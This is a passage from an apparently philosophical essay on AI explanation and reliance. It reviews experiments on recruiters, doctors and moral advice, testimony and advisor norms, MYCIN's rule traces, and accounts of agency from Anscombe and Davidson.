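To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had done in a mathematics test. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had one of three systems, which were right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and were told roughly how accurate theirs was. Each recruiter practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted.

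Recruiters working alone made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the figure was about 75.4 per cent with the weaker system and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The one-point gap between the two systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, but the p-value was still between 0.05 and 0.06. The finding about time is more secure. Recruiters working alone spent twenty seconds on each application. Those with the weaker system spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the better system spent no extra time.

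Mollick, a management scholar, overstates the result when he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, although that difference could also be due to chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers and would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better system would have been right 85 per cent of the time without interference, so its users relied on it too little. In terms of the formula, they did as well as people who switch in one disagreement out of six. Even with the perfect system, recruiters were right only about 85 per cent of the time. When these recruiters judged for themselves, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, whereas Dell'Acqua's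 model assumes that a check reveals the truth.

That conclusion is awkward for Buijsman, because evidence that people waste good advice supports automation as much as explanation. His best answer is that such experiments keep the system's accuracy fixed. They measure how much a recruiter's interference worsens decisions while the system works, but not how much her attention would help if the applicants changed and the system began to fail.

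People can also follow a system too readily. In a study of 758 management consultants, some used GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. Mollick reports that on a business problem with misleading data, consultants working alone were right 84 per cent of the time, and those with GPT-4 only 60 to 70 per cent. Buijsman adds that brief training in using GPT-4 made the results worse. Newer models might well solve that problem, but their users will meet others that the models get wrong.

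Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found similar results in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better and increase it where the person was better, perhaps because people who are good at a task are also better at spotting bad advice. Most of these experiments used older systems than today's language models.

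### Experiments on explanations

AI explanations made no significant difference in the pooled results, but individual experiments had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of displays that show which features of a case mattered to the system. Two found that the displays improved reliance, two found that they made it worse, and one found no effect.

In one of the null-result studies that Buijsman cites, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. Suggestions from an AI system changed the doses they chose, but displaying the features behind a suggestion had no further effect. Doctors who found the display useful did not respond to it more than the others did.

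Explanations often make people more likely, or less likely, to switch to the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. In an image task with 126 people, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that explanations with confidence scores helped people resist wrong advice but also led them to resist more of the correct advice. People who become more trusting or more suspicious of all the AI's advice have not learned to tell when it is wrong.

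Language models can explain every answer in fluent prose, which a display of highlighted words cannot do, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

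*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also tested explanations in ordinary language, which raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People had mainly become more willing to follow the AI, so the overall gain would shrink or disappear with a less accurate system. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people had become better at recognising bad advice.

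Other remedies have done little better. A 400-person experiment, also described in the summary of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the tasks, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model badly.

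*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives some support to the defenders of reliability. It reanalyses an earlier experiment on hotel reviews and finds that people who learned how accurate the model was could tell somewhat better when to follow it than people who saw a heatmap of influential words. Information about accuracy is part of the institutional explanation, and in this experiment it was more useful than a display of the mechanism.

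### Whether the displays explained anything

Buijsman prefers to read these results as a sign that the displays did not explain the system, though the more obvious reading is that explanations do not help. In several of the studies, people who saw the displays were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. Most philosophers of explanation think that someone who grasps an explanation of a thing can predict it better. If they are right, the displays did not give these people an understanding of the system, and the experiments are little evidence of what would happen if they had one.

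Buijsman cannot use this reply to dismiss every explanation that fails to improve decisions, because he tests explanations separately, by whether people can predict the system. An experiment in which people could predict the system but still relied on it badly would count against him.

Such a result is quite possible, because predicting an output is different from knowing whether it is correct. A doctor who has read the asthma rule can predict that the pneumonia model will give asthma patients a low risk, but she also has to know how hospitals treat these patients to see that the rule is dangerous. Most participants in the hotel experiments had no comparable knowledge of fake reviews. The reviews are all of Chicago hotels, and models trained on them tend to treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Someone who sees the word highlighted learns that the model relies on it, but has little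 idea whether it is a sensible reason to distrust a review.

The clearest successes come from explanations that make an AI's answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments, with 731 people, in which a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. When the maze was hard, such explanations led people to follow wrong answers less often. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to use. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people were weighing the effort of checking against what they could gain.

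Dell'Acqua's model of effort leads to the same prediction. His recruiter does not check a system that is right 85 per cent of the time if the effort of checking equals a fifth of the value of a right decision. If an explanation cut that effort to a tenth, checking would be worthwhile, because it would take less effort than the 15 per cent risk of error justifies.

When an AI marks a route through a maze, anyone can check whether the line runs through a wall. The line is a justification rather than a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't show how the AI found the route. The sources in a language model's answer are useful because they also let people check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the AI, while people who used its explanations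 tended to report more. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

The choice of tasks may therefore account for many of the null results. *Dissenting Explanations* used hotel reviews partly because no explanation there can prove the answer. This is a fair test of how persuasive explanations are, but people could not check the answers. Many medical questions are easier to check than a review but harder than a maze. A doctor cannot confirm sepsis from a list of influential features, but if the list includes a blood pressure recorded while the cuff was loose, she can measure it again.

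Explanations may also keep people alert. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), which Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on it more. When the chatbot began to make more mistakes, they kept relying on it as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst. Here, too, participants could check an explanation against the puzzle.

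So Buijsman's second claim holds for explanations that make an output easier to check, but has little support for other explanations. He acknowledges that the evidence is limited, but argues that people would hardly have kept up the tiring habit of explaining important decisions to one another if it did not improve those decisions. But people may have other motives, such as winning an argument or avoiding blame, and a habit that works among colleagues may not work with software.

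### Fixing mistakes later

Buijsman also argues that explanations can improve outcomes even if nobody catches an error at the time, because institutions improve by finding out why a decision went wrong. If a hospital knows only that its system missed a case of sepsis, it may not know what to change. An insurer that cannot tell why it got a claim wrong will probably repeat the mistake.

The cause of an error is sometimes easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, which it resembles. Buijsman thinks most errors will be subtler, and that an explanation could help engineers make more precise repairs. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because even engineers who know the cause can often do little except retrain the network on different data. Researchers can now change individual features inside some networks, but the changes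 can have unintended effects elsewhere. The pneumonia team's model was easier to repair because it was readable.

### Testing the person and the system together

A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this and judge the reliability of the doctor and the system as a pair. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes this approach. On its account, evidence that people and AI do better together than either does alone is one indicator of the team's reliability. Others include whether the team meets the standards of its field.

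The Swedish screening trial likewise counted the cancers that radiologists found with the software's help, not the software's own score. Such a result already includes the effects of the radiologists' laziness, stubbornness and misplaced trust. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no argument from outcomes against using it instead of a less accurate process that people can explain. He doubts this will happen often when people must either accept an output or actively disagree with it.

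His argument therefore works against anyone who infers good outcomes from a system's accuracy, as London comes close to doing. If someone has measured the outcomes, the argument only gives them reason to doubt that those outcomes will last. A trial tests one version of the software with one group of users, who may grow less attentive after a year of seeing it succeed, so a hospital would have to keep measuring outcomes.

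### Keeping the system out of the final decision

Nobody can yet explain large networks well, so strictly requiring explanations would rule them out of high-risk work. To avoid this, Buijsman proposes giving the system a task whose output differs from the final decision, so that a person can make the decision independently and explain it without mentioning the AI.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty, but does not recommend whether to diagnose sepsis. The doctor orders the tests she thinks are sensible and reads the results as usual. If someone asks why she gave antibiotics, she can cite the blood culture.

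In the formula, this design raises h, the doctor's own accuracy, and avoids the question of when to switch. But she must still rely on the system when choosing tests. If it never suggests the test that would have revealed a rare infection, she may not think of it either. She could then explain her final diagnosis completely, with every step sound, and still be wrong. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain able to judge which tests a patient needs, but they could lose that skill if software chose the tests for years.

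In the second design, which Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested in breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system worked without seeing each other's results, so the radiologist could not defer to the AI. If either raised a suspicion, further examination followed. Among 55,581 women in Stockholm, this combination found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the usual two radiologists.

Two independent readings catch more cancers than one because each finds some that the other misses. If each reader finds 80 per cent of cancers and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent. False alarms combine in the same way. If each reader wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy women, together they flag almost 10 per cent. Someone has to examine these women, and if only the software flagged a woman, nobody may be able to tell her what it detected. Buijsman accepts that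 false alarms are a drawback, but points out that the software does not make the diagnosis.

Independent judgements can also replace advice in other fields. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining them, using data from earlier experiments, including the hotel reviews. If the person and the system give only yes-or-no answers and the system is much better, combining their answers achieves little, because the best rule is always to take the system's answer. Combining is more useful if both also give their confidence. For example, a person who is 95 per cent sure, and usually right when she is that sure, should outweigh a system with 70 per cent confidence.

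The third design is the insurer's workflow from Zerilli and colleagues, in which the AI can approve claims but cannot refuse them. An employee judges the remaining claims without AI, and so can explain each refusal. Buijsman accepts the system's reliability as enough justification for the automatic payments, because claimants have no reason to contest them.

The separation is incomplete, because an employee who knows how the workflow operates also knows that every claim on her desk got a low score. The insurer may describe these claims as complicated, but she could reasonably suspect that more of them than usual are unfounded, and read them less generously.

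She may also be less accurate than the system. Suppose she judges 300 claims and is right 80 per cent of the time, where the system would have been right 90 per cent of the time. If she doesn't see the system's answers, 60 decisions will be wrong instead of 30. With s = 0, the formula leaves only h. Showing her the system's answers could reduce the errors, but she would again have to decide when to follow them. The insurer accepts more wrong decisions so that someone can explain the decisions it makes, and outcomes alone cannot justify this unless later corrections make up the difference. Buijsman's other reasons for the design concern what the insurer owes its claimants.

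The design also needs one outcome that is safe to automate. Paying a claim by mistake costs the insurer money, and its other customers eventually share the cost, but nobody goes without treatment. Such an outcome is harder to find for pneumonia. A hospital could let a model admit patients automatically and have doctors make every decision to send someone home. But the model was meant to find the patients who could safely stay at home, and doctors would still have to find them without it.

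## Advisors: giving reasons to someone who decides

Keeping a system's output away from the final decision is not always practical. A doctor on a busy ward who sees a sepsis alert has to decide immediately how to respond. If a colleague told her that the patient probably had sepsis, she could ask why, but she would not expect a thermometer to explain its reading. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system is more like the colleague or the thermometer.

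### Reading an instrument and being told

Suppose Sam takes his daughter's temperature, reads 38.2 °C, and asks Penny whether the clinic is open. She says it is. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) uses this pair of cases to explain a view held by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. The thermometer's makers may have vouched for it in general, but nobody vouched for the reading of 38.2 °C, so Sam alone is responsible for believing it. Penny personally assured him that the clinic was open, so he can blame her if it is shut.

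Freiman and Miller reply that people also pass on messages they can't vouch for. In their example, a constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is and asks a paperboy. Several neighbours pass the question along to her flat, and the answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way. If the constable objects that she was ill that morning, the boy can fairly say that he is only repeating what he heard. He has told the constable something, but vouches only for having passed it on accurately.

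Another proposal is that only something capable of insincerity can testify. Machines may meet this condition, because designers can make them insincere. For example, a call centre's recorded voice may say "your call is third in line" when the designers chose the number to keep callers from hanging up. Freiman and Miller think the condition excludes too much. A simple computer that announces a departure gate can't be insincere, but passengers learn the gate from it just as they would from an employee.

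They propose a category in between, quasi-testimony. Roughly, a machine's output is quasi-testimony if it is in language, designers made it seem enough like testimony to the user, and it conforms to a norm like the one that would apply to a person speaking in the same situation. An electrocardiogram does not qualify because it is not in language. The sepsis alert, a sentence on a screen, probably does.

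Freiman and Miller kept the "quasi" because they saw four differences between machines and people. Machines could not joke, could not leave the context they were programmed for, made errors no person would make (a payment system once charged a driver US$81 billion for a tank of petrol), and had no moral worth. Freiman and Miller expected these differences to last as long as machines ran digital code. Language models run digital code, but within a few years they could easily joke and change the subject. The differences in errors and moral worth have lasted better.

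Another difference is that someone usually already knows the information in an airport announcement. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls such announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that passengers can rely on them, because they relay what is known. A sepsis score doesn't relay anyone's knowledge, since no one had worked out the patient's risk before the model calculated it.

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the main issue is responsibility. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them, and trust is appropriate only toward someone who can answer for their own conduct. When scientists use an instrument they do not understand, they trust the people who built it and do understand it. Koskinen argues that nobody understands a neural network well enough to take full responsibility for it,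 so scientists who use one rely on it blindly.

This is probably too strict, since many ordinary systems have no one who understands all their parts. A hospital can answer for how it tested a model and which alert threshold it chose without understanding the weights. But nobody chose what the network uses as a sign of sepsis, so nobody can answer for an individual score the way Penny can answer for what she said about the clinic.

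In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) classifies beliefs by how the recipient takes the output, whatever its source. A recipient who believes what the output states treats the source as a testifier, while one who uses the output to work out something else treats it as an instrument. People sometimes treat one another as instruments in this sense. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend shares just before the crash of 1929 and decided to sell. Iizuka's AI example is ChatGPT, which often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese as losing a fight or a lawsuit. A user who knows this can substitute the right word. For such uses, a source has to be stable but need not be truthful, as with a clock that is always ten minutes fast.

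On this classification, a doctor is using a sepsis alert system as an instrument if she knows that most alerts are false and takes each one as a prompt to check the patient. A colleague who believes the alert is treating the same system as a testifier.

Iizuka also calculates how far people can protect themselves when they take outputs at face value. Let a be the probability that an output is true. Let b be the probability that the recipient sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that something she believes is true is then

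ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, this is about 93 per cent, so a careful recipient can get mostly true beliefs from a poor source. But people are often bad at telling true outputs from false ones. If they accepted 30 per cent of true outputs and 28 per cent of false ones, the rates from the hotel-review experiment, about 62 per cent of the beliefs they took from the same source would be true, compared with 60 per cent if they believed everything.

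None of this settles what an advisor owes, since a system can be an advisor whether or not its output is testimony.

### What an advisor owes

People often learn things by being told them, without an explanation. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, he is entitled to believe her if he accepts the invitation, she is trustworthy and he has no grounds for doubt. She doesn't have to give reasons, and if Sam demanded proof, he would partly be declining the invitation. A language model's answer can look like such an invitation, but no person vouches for that particular answer. Something has to replace the missing assurance, and reasons are an obvious candidate.

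Sometimes a trustworthy person's assurance is not enough. In a case by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, an experienced oncologist called Matilda has the day off when a patient's scans arrive. Nancy, a competent colleague, reads them, but only has time to tell Matilda that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient the diagnosis. She knows it is correct because Nancy is reliable, but Lackey thinks she should not assert it. The patient can reasonably expect his oncologist to explain what the scans showed and what else he might have, which Matilda can't do.

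People expect more from a specialist than a true statement, and that is enough for a norm about advisors. Someone who thinks Matilda's assertion is fine, and faults her only for coming to the appointment unprepared, still accepts that expectation. Matilda could also have said that a colleague had made the diagnosis.

Doctors who pass on an AI system's output are in Matilda's position, except that they have no Nancy to telephone. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) reports an anecdote about a woman whose cancer had gone after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. They could not say how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable on, what factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. She found them very pushy.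 She had to weigh a lower risk of the cancer returning against more months of misery, and she could not find out how far to trust the prediction.

These cases suggest that an advisor must be able to give reasons that the advisee can weigh. The advisor need not give them every time, and a printout of every multiplication in a neural network would not count, because nobody could weigh it. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina starts from the duties of the person who decides. She imagines someone choosing whether to adopt an animal that may be a dog or a wolf, with only a classifier's percentage as evidence. In her view, deciding responsibly includes an obligation to evaluate one's reasons for acting. That obligation is hard to meet with only a percentage.

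A doctor's hunch is a problem for the norm. Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) studied children in primary care in Belgium. Doctors judged from the clinical signs that 3,369 of them were not seriously ill, but in 46 of these cases they still felt that something was wrong. Two of the 46 turned out to have a serious infection, compared with four of the other 3,323. The risk was therefore about one in 23 with a hunch and one in 830 without. These figures are rough, because there were only six serious infections. Still, most parents would want a doctor to act on such a hunch even if she couldn't explain it.

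The hunches were worth acting on before researchers had worked out what prompted them. Defenders of the norm can still point out that the hunches had grounds, since they tended to occur when the child was drowsy or the parents said that this illness was unlike any before. Duede holds that trust in experts has to end with someone who has evaluated the reasons, but trust in these hunches can rest on how often they were right. That record also limits what a doctor may recommend. A hunch that is right one time in 23 justifies examining the child again that evening, but not a risky treatment.

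A weather forecast is a clearer exception to the norm. Someone who reads that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain gets no reasons and usually doesn't want any. The figure is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with that forecast, which anyone can check. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model alongside its physical one, and the public didn't need a new kind of explanation to use the forecasts. Most readers know nothing about tomorrow's rain that the forecaster has missed. A harbour master deciding whether to close a port may know more, and American government forecasters publish a written discussion of their reasoning for such readers.

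The norm should therefore be narrower. An advisor owes reasons when the advisee may know something relevant that the advisor does not, or when the choice depends on what the advisee cares about, as it did for the woman offered more chemotherapy. An advisee who has to answer to someone else, as Matilda does to her patient, also needs reasons. In other cases, an honest record of success can be enough.

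### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A separate dispute about deference concerns how much an advisee's own knowledge should count. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority's instruction replaces the reasons a person already has for or against an action, rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended this idea to belief. On her view, if a doctor says that a patient's rash is shingles, the patient should believe it because the doctor does, and give his own guesses no weight.

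In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the same view about machines "AI preemptionism". The main argument for it is that if a model has a better track record than a doctor, mixing in her own reasons only makes the answer less accurate, unless she can tell when the model is wrong.

Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. An AI system's success may lead users to assume that its output already takes into account whatever they know. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which can warn the listener, but AI systems give fewer such signs. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained output is left without reasons.

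Lackey similarly argues that people should treat human experts as advisors rather than authorities. A follower who has set aside all his own reasons has no basis for noticing when the expert says something outrageous. In her view, an expert's word is often very strong evidence, but people should weigh it with everything else they know.

Lange applies this "total evidence" view to AI. A user should defer to a system with a proven advantage, except in four situations:

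- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to replacement than its name suggests, because a user who finds none of these exceptions adopts the output, and defenders of replacement can also allow some exceptions. Lange also thinks few current systems would easily qualify for such deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

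The two views still differ in what a user has to know. Suppose one patient in ten has sepsis. A fall in blood pressure is three times as common among patients with sepsis as among others, and an alert is six times as common. A doctor who sees both signs but replaces her own reasons with the alert starts from odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by 6, which gives 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance of sepsis. A doctor who adds the alert to her own observation also multiplies by 3 and gets 18 to 9, or 67 per cent. She is right if blood pressure played no part in the alert and the two signs are otherwise independent. If the alert already reflects all the evidence in the blood pressure reading, she has counted that evidence twice, and 40 per cent is correct.

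So a doctor who lets the alert replace her own reasons needs only its track record, but one who adds it to her reasons also needs to know what went into it. A standard list of the model's inputs is enough for some purposes. But suppose the patient took a drug that morning that lowers blood pressure, and it isn't in the chart yet. To correct for this, the doctor has to know how much the low reading raised this patient's score. A counterfactual explanation could show that with a normal reading, the score would have been 30 instead of 41.

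Explanation therefore matters more if people should add advice to their own reasons. But this helps only people whose own reasons have some merit. The recruiters who overruled a perfect system would have done better to replace their reasons with its advice.

### MYCIN and its rules

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, one of the best-known early medical AI systems, to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. They modelled it on a consultant, the specialist a hospital doctor calls in for an opinion. The doctor answered questions about the patient, and MYCIN listed the likely bacteria and suggested a treatment for the doctor to weigh.

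MYCIN applied several hundred rules that its developers had written with specialists. One rule covered patients with bacteria in the blood. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, the rule gave a certainty of 0.7 that they were *Bacteroides*. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainties x and y as x + y(1 − x). A second rule with a certainty of 0.4 would raise 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.82.

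A doctor who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. If she typed WHY again, it displayed the rule that depended on the first rule's conclusion, and so on up to the overall goal. She could type HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. These were accurate mechanistic explanations, because the program had reached its conclusions by applying those rules.

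MYCIN's advice was good. In a 1979 study, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. MYCIN's treatments got an acceptability rating of 65 per cent, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for those of five Stanford specialists. But the program never went into routine use, partly because a consultation could take half an hour of typing.

Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they would demand of advisory programs. They ranked the ability to explain advice first and never making a wrong diagnosis near the bottom. This makes sense for people who intend to weigh advice, since they can tolerate errors if they can spot them. But the survey covered only what physicians wanted, and later experiments on reliance found that people often fail to spot errors even when given an explanation.

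MYCIN's explanations also left out the reasons for its rules. William Clancey, who worked on the program's successors, illustrated this with a rule that kept MYCIN from recommending tetracycline for children under eight. A doctor who typed WHY could see the rule, but not that it was there because the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who didn't know that reason couldn't see that she should break the rule if no other drug was likely to save the child.

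William Swartout (1983) found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program reduced the dose when a patient had too much calcium in the blood. It could describe this step but could not give the reason, which is that high calcium makes the drug's dangerous effects on heart rhythm more likely. The programmers had needed this knowledge to write the program, but they left it out because the program could run without it. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, generated an advice program from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded how it derived each step. When a doctor asked about calcium, XPLAIN could use this record to give the medical reason.

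A trace of rules can still help a reader who can supply the justification herself or notice that there isn't one. The pneumonia doctors knew the asthma rule was dangerous as soon as they saw it. Tracing rules and justifying them are both harder with neural networks, because their rules aren't readable and no programmer knew why they were sound.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also proposed advice with reasons as a way to make powerful AI safer. He contrasted "tool AI" with agents. Both work out which action would best achieve a goal. The agent then carries it out, while the tool presents it to a user, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky's tool is really an advisor, because it recommends an action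 and leaves the decision to the user.

A route is easy to summarise because drivers mostly care about time, distance and tolls. A plan to reorganise a hospital has thousands of consequences, and any summary a manager could read would leave out most of them. She could weigh only the consequences it included, so she would depend on how the system had selected them.

### Institutional explanation as an alternative

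Theunissen and Browning think doctors mainly need an institutional explanation. They draw an analogy with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's remark that a consent form works because patients already trust the training, certification and oversight behind it. The form is not what makes them trust the surgeon. Likewise, an accuracy figure or a highlighted scan is useful to a doctor only if she has good grounds to trust the institution that supplied it.

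For example, Google trained a system on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs to detect diabetic eye disease, and it was about 90 per cent accurate. In clinics, many photographs were blurred or dark and the system often could not read them, so it became a burden on the nurses. The accuracy figure was correct, but the nurses needed to know which photographs it applied to. Similarly, a dermatologist who knows that a melanoma classifier's training images showed mainly light skin can tell when to be wary of it, even if nobody can explain any single output.

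An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from Epic to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were about as risky. Eight months later the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and the grounds for using the model no longer held. They therefore want the explanation to include the date of the next audit.

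Their use of the pneumonia case is less convincing. They argue that a display of influential features would have shown asthma and left the doctors as puzzled as before, since no single input represented intensive care. The doctors needed to know that the model predicted deaths under the care each patient would normally receive. This is a fair criticism of such displays, but the pneumonia team found the problem by reading the rule, and an institution can explain a problem only after someone there has found it.

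An institutional explanation can still give Lange's user much of what she needs, including the system's inputs, its known errors and the domain it was tested in. Kathryn's pets' medicines made her look like a drug misuser, and a note that the score counted every prescription under a patient's name might have helped her doctor. But an institutional explanation cannot show how much one low blood-pressure reading raised a particular patient's score. American rules exempt some clinical software from regulation only if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations themselves, which requires something closer to reasons.

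### Whether people weigh a language model's reasons

Giving people reasons matters less if they ignore them. Moral advice is a good test of whether they do, because many philosophers think it is a mistake to take such advice on trust alone. It is normal to believe a physicist about states of matter, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest says so.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. The advice shifted their judgements about equally in both cases, although they rated the philosopher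 as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had set it up to give either useful or useless answers. The useless chatbot recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to one person who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share. People thought much less of the useless chatbot, but there was no sign that its advice on the dilemma influenced them any less.

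The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether the chatbot's reasons made its advice more persuasive. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option. It gave some people plausible reasons, others absurd ones (for instance, that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated), and a third group only a restatement of the dilemma, with no reasons. Plausible reasons were no more persuasive than none. Across the plausible-reason and no-reason groups, the average judgement moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from 50 (altruistic) to −50 (selfish). Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the altruistic option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. They also cite Krügel and colleagues (2026), who found that ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing a life was no more persuasive with a short justification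 than without one.

These results may not hold when the reasons are better. In the third experiment, even the plausible reasons were arguments for acting selfishly, such as breaking a promise to an uncle. People in the first experiment rated the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Most participants could also have worked out for themselves that an extra $100 would be useful, whereas a doctor who is told that low blood pressure caused an alert may learn something she did not know.

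The absurd reasons had some value, because they put people off a recommendation that had no other support. Contradictory explanations had a similar effect in one of the experiments on reliance. But people can't count on this as a safeguard, because a language model can usually write plausible reasons for a bad recommendation too.

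## Agents: explaining behaviour by goals and reasons

An advisor's recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it, so there is time to weigh the reasons for it. An agent acts without approval of each step, and people often learn what it did only afterwards. If a hospital's software cancels a patient's operation overnight, staff will want to know what caused the cancellation. They may also ask what purpose the software had in cancelling it, as they would ask a colleague. Philosophers disagree about whether that second question makes sense for an AI system.

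### What an action was for

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, put the question "Why?" at the centre of her book *Intention* (1957). In her main example, a man is pumping water into the tank of a house, and he knows the water is poisoned. When someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to kill the people in the house. Each answer gives a purpose, and each purpose is also a wider description of what he is doing. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if this kind of "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply to things he doesn't know he is doing. If the pump squeaks and a neighbour asks why he is keeping her awake, he can say he didn't know he was.

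In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a purpose can fit an action without explaining it. Suppose a doctor orders a scan that her patient needs and that also earns her a fee. She has two reasons to order it, but she may have acted on only one. According to Davidson, she acted on the reason that caused her to order the scan. He took a reason to be a desire for something together with a belief that the action will help bring it about.

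He later gave an example in which even this is not enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the other man to fall, but he does not let go for that reason. Philosophers still disagree about how a reason has to cause an action in order to explain it.

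Anscombe's account suggests checking whether an AI system's steps form a chain in which each is a means to the next. Davidson's suggests looking for states that work like beliefs and desires, and testing whether they produced the behaviour. Neither test shows whether the reasons are good, because someone can explain an action fully without justifying it, as the man at the pump does.

### Thin and thick agents

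A thin agent pursues goals. A thick agent can also recognise that something counts for or against an action, and can answer for what it does. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, takes a definition of thin agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent in this sense has

- states that represent how things are in its environment;
- states that specify how things should be;
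- the capacity to act on the environment when the two do not match.

A system can easily qualify as an agent of this kind. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, represents the position on the board, aims at positions in which it has won, and picks moves accordingly. Köhler assumes a functionalist theory of mind, on which a state is a belief or a goal if it has the right causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Animals and young children are also agents of this kind. If a dog scratches at the kitchen door to get at the food, its owner can explain the scratching by that goal without expecting the dog to justify it.

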